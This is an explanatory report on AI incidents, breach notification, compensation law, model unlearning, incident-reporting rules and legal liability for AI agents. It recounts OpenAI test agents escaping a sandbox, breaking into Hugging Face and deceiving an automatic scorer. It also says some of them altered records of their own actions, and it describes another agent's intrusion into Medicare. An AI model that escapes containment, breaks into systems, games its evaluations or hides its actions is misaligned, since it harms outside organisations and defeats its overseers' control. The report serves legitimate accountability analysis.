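OpenAI told the agency that its model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

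The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent had reached only aggregated medical statistics and that the system had not been compromised, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The claim that the system was not compromised is hard to reconcile with an outsider's software running instructions on the server. Albanese was more careful about what data the agent had reached, saying only that no personal information is believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

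OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Services Australia strengthened its own security. The government set up a taskforce to examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and commissioned PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, whose scope includes reporting obligations and criminal offences. Neither OpenAI nor the government identified any patient whose records the agent had opened, so there was no group of patients to notify or compensate. OpenAI's email came 83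 days after the intrusion, which would have delayed notice to any such patients.

### Notifying people of a breach

European law sets much shorter deadlines, but they might not have helped. A controller must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. If a breach puts people at high risk, the controller must also tell them, so that they can change a password or watch their bank account.

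These duties apply to organisations responsible for the data, and OpenAI was neither controller nor processor for the Medicare portal. Under the European rule, the agency's 72 hours would have begun only when it became aware of the breach, so the 29 days between 12 August and OpenAI's email would not have counted. The breach would also have had to involve personal data, which usually excludes aggregated statistics. Separate duties to report AI safety incidents can apply to the developer itself.

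*Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) in September 2026, describes a breach in which an attacker's AI agent logged in to an organisation's system and searched it for weaknesses on its own. The agent then altered personal data and opened invoices. The account comes from the organisation's notification to AEPD, which cautions that one case does not establish a trend. People whose data an intruder has altered may need a correction more urgently than money, because other organisations may rely on the false version.

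### Compensation under Article 82

The EU's revised product liability directive does not cover privacy infringements by themselves, so someone whose data an agent has misused would normally turn to Article 82 of the GDPR. That article lets anyone who suffers material or non-material damage from a GDPR infringement claim compensation from the controller or processor. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. If several parties are responsible for the same damage, the victim can collect the full sum from any of them.

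In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21), Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and it linked the claimant to a party he wanted nothing to do with. The company never passed the inference on, but he felt upset and exposed, and he asked for €1,000. In May 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, and that a claimant must also prove damage and a causal link between the two. It also held that national courts may not require the damage to reach a threshold of seriousness. They calculate the sum under national rules, and it must cover the damage without punishing the company.

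Later rulings address when fear of misuse counts as damage. In a case against Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21), hackers had published data on more than six million people online. The Court held in December 2023 that fear of future misuse can itself be damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. The agency had to prove that its security was adequate, and could not escape liability merely by blaming the hackers. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21), shop staff had given a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and recovered it within about half an hour, before anyone had read it. The Court held a month after the Bulgarian ruling that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough for compensation.

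The facts of a 2025 case, *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23), are closer to what a mail assistant might do. A bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to someone else who knew him. The Court held that feelings such as anger or shame can count as damage if the claimant proves them and their negative consequences.

Suppose the travel assistant pastes the colleague's message into the comments box of a hotel booking. Health data has extra protection under the GDPR, and the hotel had no need for it, so she should be able to show an infringement. She could describe her distress on learning that strangers had read about her illness. The causal link may be simple to prove once she knows what happened, but she may never find out. The GDPR gives her a right to ask the chain what data it holds and who received it, but this helps only if the chain's logs record what the assistant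 sent.

The chain could try to blame the assistant for disobeying its instructions. In *juris* (C-741/21), a 2024 case about unwanted marketing, the Court held that a company cannot avoid liability simply by pointing to a mistake by someone acting under its authority. That case concerned people, but it would be odd if delegating the work to software gave a company a better excuse.

Awards are often small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of his data when outsiders collected it in bulk. The Court of Justice of the European Union has also accepted that an apology can be enough, provided it fully compensates for the damage. If an AI assistant exposed the email of 200,000 people and each received €100, the provider would owe €20 million. If only one in a hundred claimed, it would owe €200,000, which may be less than the cost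 of better security. Collective actions by consumer groups can bring the total paid closer to the full amount.

### Concrete injury in US federal courts

In American federal courts, a claimant must first show standing, the right to bring the case. This requires a concrete injury, and a violation of a statute is not enough by itself. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files and the risk that someone might see them was not a concrete injury.

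The claimant in *Österreichische Post* was in a similar position to the 6,332, since the postal company had not disclosed its inference about him, but European law still let him try to prove that the inference had distressed him. In the United States, federal appeals courts have disagreed about when people may sue if thieves have taken their data but not yet used it. Some have let victims sue when they faced a substantial risk of identity theft and had spent time or money guarding against it. The colleague's case might be easier, because the hotel received her message and American courts have long recognised the disclosure of private facts as a harm.

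### Deleting data and deleting models

Compensation doesn't stop a company from using the data, so a victim may care more about having it deleted. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances, but agents spread the data they collect across different services. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) warns users that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and removing a connected app have different effects. If an agent has given data to a booking website, the website keeps its own copy, and the user has to ask that company separately to delete it.

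Erasing personal data from a trained model is much harder than erasing it from a database. An engineer can find a message in a database and delete it. Training, however, uses each message to slightly adjust a very large number of numerical settings, which every other message also affects. The reliable method is to remove the message from the training data and train the model again, which is very expensive.

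Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They divide the training data into separate parts, or shards, train a smaller model on each and combine the models' answers. To delete one record, engineers retrain only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on about a twentieth of the data. But if k requests arrive together and are spread at random, the expected number of affected shards is

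20 × (1 − (19/20)^k).

For 50 requests this comes to about 18, so most of the saving disappears. The smaller models may also be less accurate because each is trained on less data.

Other methods adjust a finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted information, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested methods designed to remove information while preserving a model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the information that was meant to be removed. The researchers then compressed the models by storing their settings less precisely, which is a routine way to make them cheaper to run. The figure rose to 83%, which means that much of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

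Regulators can avoid this problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose app for children had collected data without proper parental consent. WW also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

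These orders take away what a company gained from misusing data, but they do not compensate the victims. They are much easier to impose on a photo app than on a general model that millions of people and businesses use. The EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that European authorities may order the deletion of an unlawfully developed model, but they must keep their measures proportionate. The Irish regulator's approach therefore looks more promising for agents, because keeping private messages out of training avoids having to remove them from the model later.

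### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several of these rules. Companies would have to report a breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The proposal would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests, rather than consent, for much AI development, subject to safeguards and a right to object. If health data or other sensitive information remained in a model and removing it took disproportionate effort, a company could instead prevent it from appearing in the model's output. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that some information would no longer count as personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person.

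The proposal was still before the European Parliament and the Council in February 2026, when the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on it. They supported simplification but raised key concerns, according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting* (2026). They welcomed the lighter breach reporting but urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition of personal data. The separate Digital Omnibus law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties did not make these changes to the GDPR. The Commission's proposal would not change Article 82, but the narrower definition could reduce the number of people able to claim compensation under it. If someone's information no longer counted as personal data in a company's hands, that person could not claim against the company under the GDPR.

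## Detecting, reporting and repairing an incident

An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or comes close to it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, calls near misses "hazards" and uses "incident" only for actual harm. Engineers usually investigate both, since luck may be the only difference between a near miss and actual harm.

Suppose the café chain tells its purchasing agent to cut weekend waste, and late on Friday the agent cancels Saturday's bread orders from 30 small bakeries. The chain's monitoring might flag 30 cancellations in a minute, but staff could just as easily first learn of the problem when a baker calls at five in the morning with a van full of bread. They then stop the agent, including any copies already working on next week's orders. Before repairing anything, they save its logs, memory and settings, because a restart may erase the evidence of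 what went wrong.

Next they tell all 30 bakeries, including those that haven't noticed yet. Repair means reinstating later orders, paying for the wasted bread and correcting the record of any bakery that the agent has marked down for failing to deliver. Once the chain understands the cause, it should tell the bakeries, and publish the explanation if other companies use the same agent. It also has to prevent the incident from happening again, for example by requiring approval for any batch of more than three cancellations.

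Time spent on one of these steps delays the others. If the chain waits until it understands the cause before telling the bakeries, they lose the hours in which they could have sold the bread elsewhere. It is usually better to send a short notice early and correct it later, even though the first version will probably contain mistakes.

### Tracing an action to its operator

A bakery's ordering system records only that someone with the café chain's password cancelled order 318. An investigator needs matching records from the chain to find out which software cancelled the order and on whose instructions.

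| Record | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 21:04:17 UTC | Match the entry to the bakery's own log |
| Operator | Café chain, purchasing department | Find the organisation that must answer |
| Agent and run | Restocking agent, run 5512 | Find everything else the agent did in that run |
| Model and settings | Model version, prompt, permissions | Try to reproduce the error |
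| Instruction and approval | "Cut weekend waste"; no approval sought | Establish what people asked for and what they checked |
| Action and credential | Cancelled order 318 with the agent's own key | Separate this agent from others on the same account |
| Result | Bakery's system accepted the cancellation | Tell completed actions from failed attempts |

An agent identifier is a label that the agent's software attaches to each request, ideally with a digital signature so that nobody else can forge it. The label doesn't have to reveal which employee gave the instruction, as long as the bakery can reach the operator and the operator can find the run. But identifiers work only while an agent uses its own accounts, because if it logs in with someone else's password, the logs show that person's account instead.

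*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes what companies should put in an incident report from what they should keep and give to investigators on request. It emphasizes tools and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. In one example, an agent with remote access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer no longer worked. A command log could show which change did the damage, and the chain of thought might show why the agent thought the change was part of its job. Chains of thought don't always reliably show what drove a model's behaviour, so investigators should check them against the commands.

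### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

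OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible.

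| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, repairs the affected service and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
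| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity in its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
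| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI says the agents used accounts on four other services; Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits detection to a system that uses language models to sort real security signals from routine ones. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity, which is accurate only in a narrow sense. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion, and nobody at OpenAI initially connected the two.

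The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Better records inside OpenAI might have helped sooner, because many of its test runs shared one login for the service on which the agents had set up their message board, and the login alone could not show which agent had used it.

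OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that the monitoring it now uses, which reads models' chains of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, and detecting a known event in old records is easier than detecting an unfamiliar one as it happens. Searching old records is still worthwhile. After the breach, Anthropic searched its own and found three similar cases, according to Fortune (2026).

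### Who was affected, and what they learned

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed some technical records of search queries and five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI also reported that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets, where anyone could have found it, so a complete repair had to include those copies as well as the servers.

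OpenAI said on 28 July that the agents had used one account on each of four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that one of the services was Modal, which rents out computing power. OpenAI's August report confirmed this and said that the agents had taken over a Modal customer's test application. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI's report identifies the storage service only as "Organization 1".

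OpenAI promised to notify the service owners directly, but the people whose accounts the agents used may depend on the services to warn them. An account holder who never hears of the intrusion may keep using a password that was already public before the agents found it.

The explanation of the agents' motive changed too. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. In a separate investigation requested by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that about 700 agents took part and that some tried to alter the records of their own actions. The motive matters for prevention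 because better protection of the test solutions might have been enough if the agents had only wanted answers, but it would not have removed their reason to deceive the scorer.

METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, which are far better evidence than a company's summary. But OpenAI set that period, and Redwood says checking the claims in OpenAI's report was outside the investigation's scope. The outside report therefore gives stronger support to the account of how the agents behaved than to the account of why staff missed the warnings in May and June.

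### What Hugging Face asked for and received

On 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for two things, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The first was the release of the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers could study them. The second was $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. He did not sue. The request for computing power was closer to a guarantee of non-repetition than to compensation, because the sum was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses and the benefit would have gone largely to other people.

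The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported in late July that OpenAI had publicly committed to neither. It also noted that what OpenAI owes depends partly on whether the cause was a new kind of danger, which might justify an industry-wide fund, or a badly configured sandbox, which would be one company's mistake. The August findings partly support both explanations. The agents used previously unknown weaknesses, but OpenAI had also resumed testing after several warnings.

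OpenAI worked with Hugging Face's investigators, contributed to its technical account and admitted it to a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. That access addressed a problem Hugging Face had faced when commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own servers, and it advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need one.

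METR and Redwood received the traces, but the public has seen only short extracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Delangue wants a law requiring companies to publish such traces. Full publication could show attackers how the intrusion worked and expose private data that the agents had copied. Giving the complete records to investigators instead avoids most of that risk, but the company should not choose which questions they may examine.

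OpenAI also had to stop the models and change its own systems. On 20 July it ended the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July staff found another version still in use. The company paused some training for two weeks. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation's computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. On 27 June, staff had linked the alert to the agents but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

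### What companies must report

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, much faster than it told Australia about the Medicare portal. Incident reporting laws might not have required this. The main rules differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law, linked to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state |
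| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
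| US crash reporting order, as amended in 2025 | Crashes involving automated driving, including those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or hit a pedestrian | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many minor ones | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | About $28,000 per violation per day, up to a cap |

None of these rules requires the company to tell the victim. Someone injured by a driverless car knows about the crash, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in. The GDPR's duty to warn people about a high-risk breach would not have helped Hugging Face identify the intruder.

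The July intrusion fits badly into all four. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and ExploitGym was an internal test. California's provision on loss of control would not have applied because nobody died or was injured. The state's provision on deception might have, because the agents tried to conceal their actions. But it applies only when the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's law had not taken effect.

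Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This requirement applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the research model that drove the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, which makes it less clear whether the requirement applied, although OpenAI was testing that model without the safeguards that customers get.

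The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would close part of this gap. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it hurts anyone, and would require large developers to explain publicly how they identify and respond to such incidents. A broad reporting trigger brings in near misses, which are often the most useful reports, but it needs a clear definition of lost control. If every minor act of disobedience counted, such as an agent opening one forbidden file, regulators would have trouble finding the serious incidents.

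Reporting duties can also help preserve evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before it changes a system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause. A company may still need to cut the system off at once, so its engineers should know how to do that without erasing the system.

### Cruise's incomplete account

Driverless cars have the longest record of compulsory incident reporting among autonomous systems. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

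Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The day after the crash, Cruise staff played a video of it to officials but didn't mention the dragging, which they knew about. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that the staff had set out to deceive the officials.

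California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and $112,500 to a state regulator. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

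The fines came to about $2.1 million, little for a business in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, and it might have kept them longer if it had described the whole crash on the first day. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement.

### Recalls and suspensions at Waymo

A recall repairs a defect, unlike a suspension, which stops an activity while the danger remains. An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is often a software update that the operator sends to its cars, sometimes without taking them off the road. Because the operator usually owns the cars, notifying owners does not inform passengers or pedestrians.

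Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, used both measures in 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported in November that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. With such a recall, the company notifies the regulator and the public of the defect but does not remove it. Until it has a fix, the company must decide whether the cars can still operate safely, perhaps with restrictions.

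On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars blocking traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company said nobody had been hurt. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

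California could limit the suspension because freeway driving is easy to separate from the rest of the service. A complete ban might have caused injuries by sending passengers back to human drivers. Waymo's own analysis is that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure is an average over all its driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeways.

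The United States has no comparable recall system for AI agents. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. A provider that hosts its own agent can correct it for every customer at once, but it can't do this for models that customers have downloaded.

### Whether to protect companies that report

A company that reports an incident gives regulators grounds for a fine and victims evidence for a lawsuit. Its lawyers may therefore advise it to say as little as possible. One answer is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

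American aviation has given limited protection to pilots who report their own mistakes since the 1970s. Pilots report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The scheme has produced a large collection of near-miss reports that airlines and aircraft makers can study, but it was not designed for a company whose product has already injured a member of the public.

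A 2015 federal law protects companies that share certain information about cybersecurity threats and vulnerabilities. Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that these protections would expire at the end of the month unless Congress acted, which could change companies' willingness to disclose. Critics of such protection can point to Cruise. A company that expects leniency for reporting may still leave out the worst part, and one that was careless before an incident shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting it afterwards.

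The White House has relied mainly on warnings. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy all resulting harm. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force threatened consequences but did not specify them. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws might not be strong enough to support the threat. The word "immediately" also leaves open whether a company must report when it first sees an alert or when it has established what happened.

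In November the task force reportedly called for limits on the regulatory liability of companies that report incidents. This need not contradict the October demand, because the government could severely punish companies that fail to report and reduce fines for those that report promptly and completely. Limits on regulatory liability would not by themselves prevent a victim from suing, so Hugging Face could still bring a claim even if a regulator treated OpenAI leniently.

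Companies that fear lawsuits more than fines might still hesitate to report incidents. Aviation also offers a possible compromise here. In the United States, people suing for damages after an accident can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts. An AI law could similarly keep a company's analysis of its own mistakes out of court while giving victims access to the logs. This protection would help third parties only if it also depended on the company telling them that its system had harmed them.

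## Who answers for what an AI system does

Suppose the café chain tells its purchasing agent to find cheaper milk. The agent finds a leaked password online and logs in to a dairy's private network to read its prices. In the process, it overloads the software that runs the cold store, and milk worth €8,000 spoils. Nobody at the chain, the system provider or the model developer asked for or expected the break-in, and the dairy had never dealt with any of them.

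Some philosophers think nobody may be responsible in a case like this. They call the problem a responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper about machines that learn.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has three familiar premises:

1. The system caused the harm.
2. The system cannot bear responsibility for it.
3. No human chose the act that caused it.

The conclusion that nobody is responsible also depends on the assumption that people answer only for acts they chose. Matthias's version is that people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.

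The agent was one of several causes of the milk spoiling. The chain gave it a goal and internet access, the provider built it without a check on passwords it found, and somebody leaked the password. Courts often find that several people caused the same harm. But they sometimes excuse a careless person when someone else's free and deliberate act led to the damage, as when a burglar climbs a ladder that a builder left outside. If courts treated an agent's choices like the burglar's, companies would become safer from lawsuits as their agents became more autonomous.

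The agent can't bear legal responsibility, because it owns nothing to pay with and imprisoning it would make no sense. Perhaps a future system could deserve blame, but the dairy's claim doesn't depend on that. An employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash even if the driver deserves blame.

People chose the agent's goal, its permissions and how closely to watch it, even though no human chose the break-in. Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, and this applies to agents built on language models. Still, a company can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act, just as the owner of an aggressive dog can foresee a bite without knowing which visitor it will bite. After the intrusions at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, a company that gives a capable agent internet access would struggle to argue that a break-in was unimaginable.

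The assumption about choice is the weakest part of the argument. Employers pay for crashes they did not choose, and a café that fails to pay for its bread breaks its contract even if a software fault stopped the payment. The assumption is more plausible for blame than for compensation. It might be unfair to call the purchasing manager a hacker, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the milk. A legislature can fill a gap in compensation by naming someone who must pay, but a gap in criminal law is much harder to fill because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge.

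### Ways to connect an act to a company

Lawyers have four main ways of dealing with the break-in.

| Approach | What connects the chain to the act | Effect on the dairy's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent as a tool | The chain was using the software | The chain can't disown the agent, but the dairy still needs a ground of liability, such as carelessness |
| Authorisation | The chain gave the agent authority, or led others to think so | Little help, since nobody authorised a break-in |
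| Vicarious liability | The agent committed a wrong while doing the chain's work | A great help, if software can commit a wrong |
| Legal personality | Nothing, because the agent itself is liable | Depends on how much money the agent has |

American law mostly starts by treating AI systems as tools. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. This works well until a rule depends on what someone knew or intended. A tool has no knowledge or intentions, so the court has to look for them in a person, who may not have known what the system was doing when it acted.

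Authorisation comes from agency law, which lets one person act for another. Actual authority covers what the person represented has agreed to. Apparent authority covers what that person has led the other side to believe is authorised. If the café chain's agent orders coffee from a roaster that has filled its orders for a year, the chain may have to pay even if the order broke an internal rule the roaster did not know about. But the roaster's belief must be reasonable, and an order ten times the usual size might give it reason to doubt that the agent was authorised.

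Strictly speaking, a program cannot be an agent under the *Restatement*, because an agent must be a person. Most American states reach a similar result for contracts through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would go further and treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. He argues that companies would otherwise have a reason to replace human workers with software, since they would both save on wages and escape liability.

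A human agent also owes loyalty to the person she represents. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It would extend this duty to software, according to a summary from his office, which describes AI agents acting "with a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Such a duty might stop a shopping agent from favouring shops that pay its provider. It would not help the dairy, which was not the agent's user, and even a user could recover money only if a company were held responsible for the disloyalty.

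### Vicarious liability when software commits no wrong

If a human buyer had broken into the dairy's network to get a better price, the dairy could probably have sued the café chain without showing that the chain had supervised him badly. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Applying the same rule to AI agents would help their victims, who rarely know how a company supervised its software.

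An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no legal duty to breach. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, takes the view in its statement on AI harms that AI has no legal personality in English law, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes to change this by making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but no rights. A court could then find that the agent itself had broken the law. The dairy would have to prove that the agent broke the law and that the breach was connected with the chain's business, but not that the chain was careless.

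A simpler alternative is for courts to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. The Institute calls this the "fictive" approach and acknowledges that it is easier to introduce and closer to the way people already talk. The Institute mainly objects that agents may soon do things no human could, such as copying themselves, handing tasks to the copies and erasing their own memory. The comparison also fails for laws written only for AI, since no human could break them.

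The simpler approach is good enough for the break-in at the dairy, because a person who used a leaked password to enter a private network would plainly be in the wrong. It would be harder to apply to an agent that made 10,000 copies of itself, which were each harmless but together took the dairy offline. Legal duties for AI would not make that case easy either. A court would still need a standard of care for software, and it might compare the agent with a careful human or with other agents on the market. Someone would also have to decide who counts as the employer, because the chain gives the agent its tasks, but the provider and the model developer did most of the equivalent of training and supervising a human worker.

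### The case for and against AI personality

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a legal status for robots. Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status.

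The law already lets companies, which aren't human, own property, sign contracts and appear in court. If an agent could do the same, the dairy would have one defendant instead of several suppliers blaming one another. The law could require the agent's owners to give it money or insurance before it started work.

The main objection to giving agents legal personality is also about money. Suppose every agent had to hold €50,000, and one of them caused €2 million of damage. Its victims would recover only 2.5% of their losses unless they could also sue the companies behind it. The agent's legal personality would add little if they could sue, but if they could not, companies would have a reason to give their riskiest work to agents with small funds. A legislature can require insurance without making agents legal persons, as it does for cars. It is also unclear whether the threat of losing its fund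 would make an agent more careful, whereas a company's directors may fear for their savings and reputations.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts opposed electronic personality. In October 2020 the European Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also rules it out in a model bill from July.

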